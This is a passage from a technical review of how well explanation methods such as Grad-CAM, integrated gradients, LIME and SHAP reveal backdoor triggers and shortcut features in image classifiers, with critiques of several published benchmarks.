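Grad-CAM has no baseline, but its grid is coarse. For a ResNet-50 it is only 7 by 7, as *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) describes, so each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. A trigger 16 pixels wide fills at most

$$\frac{16^2}{32^2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

of one cell. If it lies where four cells meet, it may fill only a sixteenth of each.

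Stretching the map does not recover the missing detail. Suppose the trigger fills the upper left quarter of a cell in the middle of the image, and Grad-CAM correctly gives that cell the only positive score. The stretched map is brightest at the centre of the cell and fades equally on all sides. The trigger has 256 pixels, and the map's 256 highest-scoring pixels are spread evenly over the cell's four quarters. Only 64 of them belong to the trigger, so trigger recall is 25% even though Grad-CAM highlighted the best possible cell. *F-CAM* (2021) also notes that stretching does not use the image's colour or texture, so the edges of the bright region may not follow the edges of the object.

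A small target can also fall between the centres of the cells. The map's peak then can't lie inside the target, whatever weights the method gives the filters. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) calculates that a target's exact position stops mattering only when the target spans at least two cells in each direction. In a ResNet-50, two cells span 64 pixels, the width of the patches that Casper and colleagues planted. The square triggers in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues were all smaller.

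Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer can help. In *Explainability Matters*, maps from a middle layer located the trigger on chest radiographs more precisely than maps from the last layer. A likely reason is that each cell in a later layer combines information from a wider area of the image. A finer grid can't explain the improvement, because the researchers chose a middle layer whose grid had the same dimensions as the last one. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating one class from another as they moved to earlier layers of a ResNet.

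### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

A map may also be incomplete because the trigger doesn't act alone. Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Xplain*, argue that a backdoor's effect can depend on how the trigger relates to other parts of the image, and that existing methods overlook this. In their example, a trigger in the top right corner of a picture changes the prediction from "tree" to "forest", but the same trigger has no effect in the bottom right corner. They conclude that moving the trigger broke a link between it and the tree.

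A simpler explanation for the example is that the network may have learned a trigger that works only in one corner of the picture. Moving the trigger changes its position in the picture as well as its position relative to the tree. Keeping the trigger in place and moving or replacing the tree would distinguish the two explanations.

Xplain, their method, is a variant of integrated gradients with two changes to the path from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$. It adds random "speckle" noise in proportion to each pixel's brightness, which should keep the output changing and so prevent saturation. It also adds the baseline a second time, so that the baseline's colours affect more of the path. The images along the path are

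$$p(t) = x' + t\,\big(x' + t\,(x - x' + x + \varepsilon x)\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Xplain averages the gradients at these images and, like integrated gradients, multiplies the average by $x_i - x'_i$. A separate sensitivity score then measures how closely the most important pixel's attribution is related to those of other pixels.

Kumari and colleagues compared Xplain with integrated gradients and three of its variants on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They used three ResNets and four scores based on adding, sharpening or removing the top-ranked pixels. Xplain did best in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes narrowly (75.9 against 75.8 in one case). These scores do not measure how well a method marks triggers.

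To test triggers, Kumari and colleagues trained networks on images with one or two small marks, such as a cross and a star. In each case, the triggers covered either 0.45% or 0.9% of the image, or squares about 15 and 21 pixels wide at the usual image size. With a single cross, integrated gradients and one of its variants highlighted the trigger better than Xplain. The researchers still preferred Xplain's map because it also highlighted the surroundings, which they believe contribute to the error. With two marks, Xplain highlighted both, while the other methods did poorly at finding the second.

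Kumari and colleagues' last experiment does demonstrate an interaction. They trained a network to change its prediction only when two patches appear together. With the smaller patches, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time with one patch alone, 3.4% with the other and 98.9% with both. These rates are stronger evidence of the interaction than any of the maps. The researchers report that only Xplain identified the relationship between the patches and was not misled by a single one, but they give descriptions rather than a score, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

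The formula also casts doubt on two claims made for Xplain. With a black baseline, $x' = 0$ and the path becomes $t^2(2 + \varepsilon)x$. The second baseline drops out, and a black pixel stays black along the whole path because the noise is proportional to its brightness. The pixel's score is zero after the final multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$, so the blind spot remains. Kumari and colleagues also state that the scores add up to the change in the output along the path. This fails even when the model is a weighted sum of the pixels. The scores then add up to the model's output for the original image, but the output at the end of the path is on average twice as large.

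Integrated gradients is also somewhat sensitive to interactions, because the gradient for each pixel depends on the values of all the others along the path. But the map gives only one number per pixel, so it can't show which other pixels that number depends on.

### When a partial map is right

All these explanations assume that the network uses the whole trigger. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) questions that assumption. A network learns whatever distinguishes the poisoned images, and one corner of a patch may be enough. A map that marks only this corner would be faithful, but it would score low when compared with a mask of the whole trigger.

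Their experiments concern a broader effect they call trigger generalisation, in which patterns that never appeared in training can also activate the backdoor. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using two trigger patterns and poisoning 5% of the training images. They then used Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patterns that push images into the target class, to generate 1,000 patterns for a network. Many of these were far from the original trigger's position yet activated the target class more strongly than the original trigger did.

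Before testing the maps, Ya and colleagues changed the scoring rules of Lin and colleagues. They took absolute values for every method and selected as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger contains. They also compared these pixels directly with the trigger instead of drawing a rectangle around them. These changes raised LIME's intersection over union from a range of 0.002 to 0.184 to a range of 0.879 to 1.

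For each dataset, they then scored the methods on three of the patterns the search found, using each pattern as both the trigger and the mask. The table averages the published intersection-over-union scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original triggers | CIFAR-10, found patterns | GTSRB, original triggers | GTSRB, found patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
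| Feature ablation | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIME is clearly the best method on the original triggers but falls behind occlusion and feature ablation on the found patterns. Ya and colleagues conclude that benchmarks based on ordinary backdoors are unreliable.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the reason for the change is less clear. The patterns found by the search also differ from the original triggers in size and shape. On a CIFAR-10 network with a nine-pixel trigger, they covered the equivalent of about 21 pixels on average. Some methods may be worse at marking patterns of this kind. The patterns may also have little to do with the planted backdoor. Searches can find patterns that push images into a chosen class even in untampered networks, and Ya and colleagues acknowledge that these are very difficult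 to tell apart from variants of a trigger.

### Training a network to accept fewer triggers

Ya and colleagues propose a backdoor that responds to fewer patterns. They call it a generalization-limited backdoor watermark, because its purpose is to test explanation methods rather than to attack anyone. During training, a search repeatedly looks for a pattern that activates the target class but hardly overlaps with the original trigger. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

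$$L(x,\ y) + L(x_{\text{trigger}},\ y_t) + L(x_{\text{found}},\ y)$$

where $L$ is the error, $y$ the correct class and $y_t$ the target class. The network thus learns to classify clean images correctly, to output the target class for the original trigger, and to ignore the pattern that the search has found.

When the Neural Cleanse search was repeated on the finished networks, all 1,000 patterns activated the backdoor in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network well enough to count as effective, but only 42% of them resembled the original trigger. On the new network, just 63 patterns were effective, and all of them resembled the trigger. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.7% to 78.3%, which would be unacceptable in a product but matters less in a network built only for testing.

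The threshold for "resembled" was low. On CIFAR-10, a pattern needed an intersection over union above 0.3, which two nine-pixel patterns reach if they share five pixels. On GTSRB, the threshold was 0.18, which they reach if they share three. One pattern found on the new GTSRB network had an intersection over union of 0.354 with the original trigger, yet it succeeded on 93.8% of images, compared with 90.2% for the original.

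The new training also does not address networks that learn only a corner of the trigger. The search is allowed to overlap with at most 5% of the original trigger, which is less than half a pixel for a nine-pixel square. It therefore never tests a fragment of the trigger, and the network never learns to ignore one. If a network has learned only a corner, a map that marks only part of the trigger could still be faithful.

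On the new networks, LIME ranked first, occlusion second and feature ablation third for both datasets. Ya and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the evaluation is more faithful. But the three methods ranked in the same order on ordinary networks once the team had corrected the scoring rules, so the corrections seem to have mattered more than the new training for comparing methods on the original trigger.

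### Testing the fragments

Someone who knows the trigger can test which parts of it the network uses. The tester takes images from classes other than the target class and makes three sets of copies. One set gets only the part of the trigger that the map marks, another gets only the unmarked part, and the third gets the whole trigger. All other pixels stay unchanged. The tester can then compare the attack success rates of the two parts to infer a possible reason why the map marks only one of them.

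| Marked part alone | Unmarked part alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | The network mainly uses the marked part, so the partial map is largely faithful |
| Works | Works | Either part is enough, and the map has missed one |
| Fails | Fails | The network needs both parts together |
| Fails | Works | The map has marked the wrong part |

The two-patch network of Kumari and colleagues belongs in the third row, since neither patch had much effect alone. In the example from Lin and colleagues, a few leftover trigger pixels still caused the error, so an unmarked part can work alone. That rules out the first and third rows, and testing the marked part would distinguish between the other two.

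Real results may fall between "works" and "fails", so it helps to measure the scores themselves. If $S_{ab}$ is the target score with both parts present, $S_a$ and $S_b$ the scores with one part and $S_0$ the score with neither, the interaction between the parts is

$$I = S_{ab} - S_a - S_b + S_0$$

If either half of the trigger is enough on its own, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If both halves are needed, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. If each half adds 0.5 to the score, $I = 0$. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each half in all three cases, but $I$ is different in each. The logit is a better score than the probability, because a probability close to 1 can make independent parts look redundant.

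The tester should also try random fragments of the same size as the marked part. If they work equally well, there is nothing special about the marked part. Repeating the tests at several positions and on different backgrounds would show whether the trigger depends on the rest of the image. A nine-pixel trigger has only 511 possible fragments, so a tester could try them all. A 64 by 64 pixel patch has too many to try, so a more practical method is to cut it into 16 tiles and test each tile alone, then the patch without each tile, which takes 32 tests.

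An engineer who doesn't know the trigger can still copy the marked region of a suspicious image onto other images. If the predictions for many of them change to the same class, the region contains something that controls the prediction, even if the map has missed part of the trigger.

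## Shortcuts without a clear outline

An engineer can test a patch or a printed tag by copying the marked region onto other images, but many shortcuts have no outline to copy. A network may rely on how blurred, bright or noisy a picture is, or on the colour, texture or size of the object it should recognise. An explanation map shows where the output depends on the pixels, but not which property of those pixels matters. If the property belongs to the object, the map highlights the object and looks reassuring, even though the network is using a shortcut.

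Two networks can use different properties of the same pixels and still produce the same explanation map. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are the values of neighbouring pixels on a bird. A "brightness" network computes $p + q$, and a "texture" network computes $p - q$, which measures how much the plumage varies from one pixel to the next. The gradients are 1 and 1 for the brightness network and 1 and −1 for the texture network, so the two maps are identical once the software takes absolute values. Gradient times input has the same problem, because it gives $p$ and $q$ for the brightness network and $p$ and $-q$ for the texture network, which also match in absolute value. *Explaining in Style* (2021) makes a similar point about size and colour, and *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) does so about colour, pattern and texture.

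### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Maps reveal a shortcut best when it fills the background and doesn't overlap the object. In their 2020 debugging tests, Adebayo and colleagues placed cut-out birds on pictures of the sky and cut-out dogs on pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was right on 97% of test pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned to use the background.

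The team computed explanation maps for 190 pictures with 15 methods and compared them with two ground-truth masks, using the similarity index SSIM. The strict mask gives the whole background full importance and the animal none. The relaxed mask is the strict mask weighted by the map the same method produces for that background without the animal. The table shows eight of the methods.

| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
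|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the relaxed mask, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the spurious background.

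The relaxed mask overstates how well the methods do, however. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, has the highest score against the relaxed mask and nearly the lowest against the strict one. Because the relaxed mask comes from the method being tested, a high score mainly shows that adding the animal hardly changed the map of the background, not that the map marked the background strongly. The strict scores are better evidence. Apart from VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, every method scored between 0.44 and 0.70, whereas maps of random noise had almost no similarity to the real ones.

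Even a good score here is weak evidence that maps will help in harder cases. If a map is bright over the sky and dark over the bird, the user has an obvious reason to distrust the network, without knowing whether it responded to the blue, the smoothness or the lack of bamboo stems. In later tests by the same group, maps did much worse when the shortcut was a blurred background.

### Doubts about the correct answer

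Zhou and colleagues object that the strict mask may not be the right answer. They confirmed that a network trained on these pictures can reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both together. A map that marks both the bird and the sky could therefore be faithful to the network but would still score lower against the strict mask.

A background with a dog-shaped hole in it still reveals the dog. An explanation map that neatly leaves out the animal might therefore come from a network that ignores the animal or from one that uses its contour.

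The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for a correct prediction, but it does not answer this objection, because the animal might be enough too, just as either half of a redundant trigger can be. The finding that maps give the background substantial weight still holds, since the network demonstrably uses it, but how much weight the animal should get is unknown.

### Forcing a network to use a known change

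Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the original content useless. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that networks easily confuse, such as two kinds of tern. They then kept each photograph's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. Finally, they made one visible change to every photograph whose new label was "positive" and left the others alone.

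A network that ignores the change can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so even a network that identified every bird correctly would score about 50%. A network that scores 95% must be using the change, because the chance of reaching 95% by luck on a test set of 200 photographs is less than 1 in $10^{43}$.

The team used five changes, which imitate accidents of data collection:

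- blurring everything outside a circle, as a photographer might do to emphasise the subject
- dimming the centre of the picture, as different lighting might
- shifting the hue within a stripe, as a faulty colour conversion might
- replacing random pixels within a stripe with random colours, as data loss might
- adding a watermark, "IMG" and four digits, at a random place within a fixed rectangle.

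For each change, they defined a region $F$ containing every pixel that the change could affect, and measured the share of the map's total score that fell inside it:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. Because nothing outside $F$ helps to predict the label, a faithful map should score close to 100%. A map of random scores would get the percentage of the image that $F$ covers.

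They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random change, and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None of the five consistently placed close to 100% of the total score inside the region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image. On average, a pixel inside the region therefore got about 3.3 times the score of one outside, but nearly a third of the total fell on pixels that could not have helped. The results also depended strongly on the kind of change, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect can't tell how far to trust the map.

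The attribution percentage penalises faint scores across the background, as did the pixel error in the first version of the benchmark by Casper and colleagues. If a map gives a score of 1 to a region covering 5% of the image and 0.1 to everything else, the attribution percentage is only 34%. Some maps that did badly may therefore have been more useful to a person than their percentages suggest.

Even a perfect score would not guarantee that a user understood the fault. The birds usually appear near the middle of the photographs, so an ideal map of a network that relies on the dimmed centre would highlight roughly where the bird is. The user would probably conclude that the network recognises birds, although it measures only brightness. An ideal map of the blurred photographs would highlight the surroundings, so the user might think the network relies on branches or water.

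### Do maps follow the network's reliance?

Even if a map's absolute score is hard to interpret, the score should rise as a network comes to rely more on the change. Zhou and colleagues tested this by computing maps at intermediate stages of training. On these data, a network can become more accurate only by using the change more, so the attribution percentage should rise with accuracy. This trend was clearest for SHAP with the watermark and very weak or noisy for the other methods and changes.

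They also varied how visible each change was while keeping its region fixed. For instance, the watermark's font size ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, and the share of replaced pixels in the noisy stripe ranged from 2% to 10%. SHAP with the watermark was the only combination in which more visible changes consistently scored higher. Even that trend is of limited use, because people need maps most for the artefacts they can't easily see.

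A third experiment made the birds informative again by raising $r$ from 0.5 towards 1. The network could then use both the bird and the change, so there was no single correct percentage, but Shapley values give a lower limit. They average the gain in accuracy from learning about the change before the bird and after it. For a perfect network, the gain is 0.5 if the change comes first, because accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. If the bird comes first, accuracy has already reached at most $r$, so the change adds at least $1 - r$. Dividing the average by the total gain of 0.5 gives

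$$\text{share of the change} \ \ge\ \frac{0.5 + (1-r)}{2 \times 0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$, for example, the change should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's score for the watermark fell clearly as $r$ rose. The gradient followed the expected range too, but only on images that contained the watermark. The other four changes showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. A user therefore can't read the map as a measure of how much the network depends on the change. The mismatch does not prove that SHAP's calculation is wrong, however, since the limit concerns accuracy over a whole dataset and SHAP divides up the output for one image.

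Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on a map. Developers would train networks that must use a known feature, then check whether the explanation method highlights it. This can rule out a method that fails on blur or hue, but passing is evidence only about the kinds of shortcut the developers thought to plant.

### When the cue is something missing

In these experiments, only the positive class had the watermark, so a network could classify the other photographs by the watermark's absence. The correct map of an unmarked photograph would then highlight the empty rectangle where the watermark might have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the rectangle as the correct region for both classes, and they criticise earlier benchmarks for often ignoring this possibility.

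The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network checks for the watermark and defaults to the negative class if it finds none. LIME, which hides parts of an image, can cover a watermark that is there but is unlikely to create one in an unmarked photograph.

A small formula shows why. Let $w$ be 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if not, and let the score for the unmarked class be

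$$S = 1 - w$$

On an unmarked photograph, $w$ stays 0 whichever part the software covers, so every pixel scores 0. On a marked photograph, covering the watermark raises $S$ from 0 to 1, so the watermark scores −1 in the map for the unmarked class, even though that is the wrong class for the photograph.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called non-target attribution, in which the user computes the explanation for a class on images from other classes and looks for negative scores. The paper demonstrates it with a tiny network that checks whether an image contains a green pixel. On images without one, integrated gradients for the "no green" class marked only the red and blue pixels. On an image with a green pixel, integrated gradients for the same class gave that pixel a negative score. Taking absolute values, or setting negative totals to zero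 as Grad-CAM does, would hide this effect.

Ordinary classifiers also seem to use the absence of features. Hesse and colleagues took the image patches that most suppressed each channel in the last layer of a ResNet-50 and pasted them into the corners of images that strongly activated the channel. The average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with these patches, and to 0.16 with random ones. Some channels responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed, which would help the classifier tell the two apart.

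Their most practical experiment concerns skin lesions. In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. The team made an artificial version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. They then trained three networks, the first with no correction. The second received a penalty during training whenever its map for "benign" highlighted the patch. The third received a penalty for the "malignant" map as well, so that the patch could not count against malignancy. The table shows each network's accuracy on each kind of image.

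| Maps penalised | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| "Benign" only | 96% | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| "Benign" and "malignant" | 91% | 74% | 43% | 88% |

With a penalty on only the "benign" map, the network still classified malignant lesions with a patch beside them as benign 83% of the time. The "benign" map would have made the fault seem largely gone, because the share of attribution inside the patches fell from 40% to 8% on images like those in training. But in the "malignant" map of a benign image with a patch, the patch had a negative score, which means the network still used it as evidence against malignancy.

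Adding the second penalty raised the average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. According to the table, the network still misclassified 57% of malignant lesions with a patch, which suggests that some of the bias remained, although Hesse and colleagues say that the method successfully removes it. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed for training in this experiment, and that computation grows with the number of classes.

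### Three backdoors in medical images

Attackers can deliberately choose triggers without outlines. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, compared two such triggers with an ordinary visible one. They poisoned 10% of the data in each experiment, trained ResNet-50 networks, and computed explanation maps with the plain gradient, gradient times input and Guided Grad-CAM.

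The "binary" trigger exploited the black background of brain scans. In scans without a tumour, the team changed every pixel with the value 0 to 1, which a person would not notice, and labelled the scans "tumour". The trigger succeeded on every test image. In the example shown, the plain gradient map clearly highlighted the background, while the other two methods highlighted other regions. Gradient times input probably failed because the altered pixels have a value of only 1, so brighter brain tissue can easily outweigh them.

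The plain gradient also partly highlighted the background of a scan with a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the trigger. They may be right, but only a comparison with untampered networks could confirm it.

The second attack shifted the pixels of the scan slightly according to Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics. This trigger succeeded on 96% of images. The distortion affects both the brain and its surroundings, so there is no specific location for a map to highlight. If the correct region is the entire image, every possible map has an attribution percentage of 100%.

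The team instead tested the maps by removing or adding pixels in order of their scores and tracking how the prediction changed. The resulting curves were erratic, which suggests that the distortion and the real signs of disease occupy the same places, so ranking the pixels cannot separate them. This trigger was easier for a person to see than the binary one, but it showed up less clearly in the curves.

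The visible trigger was pen ink on skin photographs. ISIC contained 335 photographs with pen marks, 294 of which showed benign lesions, and the team labelled all of them malignant. The attack succeeded on 96% of test images. In the published example, all three methods highlighted the ink and none highlighted the lesion.

Nikulins and colleagues conclude from the removal and addition curves that maps detect binary triggers better than pen marks. In their example maps, however, all three methods highlighted the ink and only one highlighted the altered background. The curves are also hard to compare, because each averages 25 images and the team replaced removed pixels differently in each experiment. They used white in the pen-mark experiment, but the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so replacing pixels with white can itself push the prediction towards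 the target class.

The clearest result is that the methods differed on the binary trigger. A user who looked only at Guided Grad-CAM would have seen a plausible map, even though the network had a backdoor that worked every time.

### Size, position and colour

Some shortcuts are not even a pattern in the pixels. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, argue that maps can miss a network's sensitivity to rescaling, to moving an object, or to the overall colour profile. They state this as a reason for using another approach and do not measure it, but a simple case supports them. Suppose a white object lies on a black background and the network's output is the object's area:

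$$S = \sum_i x_i$$

If a network measures an object's area, gradient times input gives every pixel of the object a score of 1 and every background pixel 0. The map is a filled silhouette, which a network that recognises the object's shape might also produce. Only resizing the object would distinguish the two. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that learned the positions of stars and moons instead of their shapes, and its map could also have been centred on each star.

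Bender and colleagues describe a real dataset with this fault. It contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, which the network must classify as "primordial" or "growing". Biologists distinguish them by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. There are 776 small primordial and 459 large growing follicles, so a rule based on size alone would be right on 82% of the images. The network's average accuracy across the four combinations of size and class was only 65.9%. When the team generated altered images to change the network's prediction, the follicle's size changed instead of the relevant cells. A map that highlighted the follicle would not have revealed this.

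Eye photographs have a similar ambiguity. Doctors look for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, with the cup-shaped hollow inside it. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained glaucoma classifiers and found that SHAP highlighted the disc, as a doctor would hope. Accuracy tests also looked reassuring, because networks given only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, while those given the rest of the image reached 0.58, close to guessing.

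The team then tested size directly. For networks trained on photographs with the disc blacked out, they enlarged the black area in glaucoma images only, and the AUC rose. For networks trained on the disc alone, even the smallest enlargement of the visible area in glaucoma images raised the AUC to 1.0. These networks evidently respond to size, although a larger visible area also reveals more of the surrounding retina. The test is less conclusive about networks trained on whole photographs. Still, it shows that a highlighted disc doesn't establish that the network compares the disc with the cup.

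Sourget and colleagues blacked out a rectangle around the lungs in chest radiographs, and networks could still detect fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in images without the lungs. On such images, SHAP highlighted areas near the edges, with no apparent explanation for why they were useful. But when the network relied partly on a pacemaker to detect an enlarged heart, the map showed the pacemaker and the reason was easy to guess. Sourget and colleagues warn that maps of single images may miss shortcuts that affect the whole picture, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

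A colour shortcut can be just as hard to recognise. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a detector that treated red digits and the digit one as normal and everything else as unusual. Its heatmaps marked the bar of a seven and the loop of a nine, which distinguish them from a one, but did not show that colour also mattered. Altered images revealed this, because the detector treated the same digits as normal once they were red.

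Which of these properties to suspect depends on the kind of image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one property at a time and found that networks trained on ImageNet depend mostly on local shape, contrary to an influential earlier claim that they favour texture over shape. Models for satellite and aerial images were strongly sensitive to texture, while medical models relied more evenly on several properties, including colour.

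A map can give more information if it scores something other than pixels. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) splits the image into wavelets, which are small patterns with a definite position and scale, and calculates the gradient with respect to the strength of each one. In the two-pixel example, this replaces $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$ and half their difference $d$, so that $p = m + d$ and $q = m - d$. The brightness network computes $p + q = 2m$ and the texture network computes $p - q = 2d$. The gradients with respect to $m$ and $d$ are 2 and 0 for the brightness network and 0 and 2 for the texture network, so the two maps are no longer the same.

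On a photograph of an elephant, the method separated fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges at the same place on the trunk and ears. Such a map should reveal a network's reliance on noise or fine texture, but it might not reveal reliance on a follicle's size, because the follicle's coarse outline matters both to a network that measures size and to one that recognises shape.

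## Maps that highlight features the model does not use

An engineer who sees a hospital tag highlighted in an explanation map will probably suspect that the network relies on it. That is reasonable only if maps of sound networks usually don't highlight such tags. In Adebayo and colleagues' planted-shortcut tests on dog photographs, maps matched the tag about as well when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. These false alarms waste time. They also lead people to miss real faults, because people learn little from a warning that appears nearly everywhere.

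### How much a bright tag is worth

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 5% of networks rely on a hospital tag, and that a map highlights the tag in 90% of those networks and in 70% of sound ones. The probability that a network with a highlighted tag is faulty is then

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.9}{0.05\times 0.9+0.95\times 0.7}=\frac{0.045}{0.71}\approx 6.3\%$$

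Among 1,000 networks, the map would highlight the tag in 45 faulty ones and 665 sound ones, so a highlighted tag raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 6.3%. An engineer who followed up every highlighted tag would investigate 710 networks to find 45 faults. If she ignored highlighted tags because nearly all were harmless, she would miss all 45 faults.

A more sensitive map would hardly help. If it highlighted the tag in every faulty network, the probability that a highlighted tag indicates a faulty network would rise only to 7.0%. If it instead highlighted the tag in just 10% of sound networks, that probability would be 32%. A benchmark that measures only how well maps find real triggers therefore omits the false positive rate, which matters more here.

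Looking at more maps of the same network may not help either. If the maps highlight the tag because it has sharp edges, they will highlight it in every tagged radiograph, so ten maps are hardly better evidence that the network uses the tag than one map is.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps highlight a watermark because the network has learned to use it or because it stands out in the picture. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and trained small convolutional networks to tell them apart. The watermark was a pale, translucent logo with text near the top of the picture, covering about 12% of the pixels. There were three versions of the training data:

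- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, so it was a shortcut.
- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it said nothing about the label.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

The team trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The confounded networks learned the shortcut, as their AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored 0.89 in both cases.

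Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test picture with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and calculated

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average score of a watermark pixel}}{\text{average score of a pixel in the whole image}}$$

RIW stands for "relative importance on watermark". A value of 1 means that the watermark's share of the total score equals its share of the pixels, which is 12%. A value of 2 means that its share of the score is about 24%. The table shows averages of the published results for cats and dogs on watermarked pictures. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the last two rows use no network.

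| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge detector | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pixel brightness | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 for all five methods. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned about the label, the first column would be far higher than the other two. It is only slightly higher than the second, and the highest scores come from networks that had never seen a watermark and so could not have learned to use it. An engineer who treated a bright watermark as a sign of a shortcut would have suspected those networks most.

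Clark and colleagues also found that, across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

The 2% to 3% figure makes the maps look somewhat worse than they are. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between those two groups obscures the effect of training. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that the type of training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. That is a real difference, but an engineer who had only one network and nothing to compare it with could not make much use of it.

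### Is the watermark really unused?

A feature can affect a network's output without being informative about the label. Clark and colleagues point out that a network trained on balanced data may need the watermark pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Highlighting those pixels would then be correct, even though the network has no shortcut. Unfamiliar watermarks also slightly disturbed the predictions of the networks trained without them, which scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark.

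The team did not measure how much adding the watermark to a picture changed each network's output, which would have shown how faithful the highlighting was. The study therefore shows that these maps are poor at separating shortcuts from other conspicuous features, but it is weaker evidence that the highlighted pixels had no effect on the network. Either way, the engineer would see a bright watermark on the map and might try to fix a network that needs no repair.

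The explanation map may also have highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs partly because the tag was visually prominent. But Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the classifier by removing and adding the tag, and confirmed that it relied on the tag.

### The same pictures with inverted numbers

To find out what makes a feature "stand out" for these methods, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that 0 was the brightest colour and 1 the darkest. This changes the network's input values but not the picture a person sees. The retrained networks were about as accurate as before.

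The maps changed a great deal. With gradient-based SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the score of the watermarked area in all three kinds of network. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks and no visible shift for the third kind. With the deconvnet and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the score.

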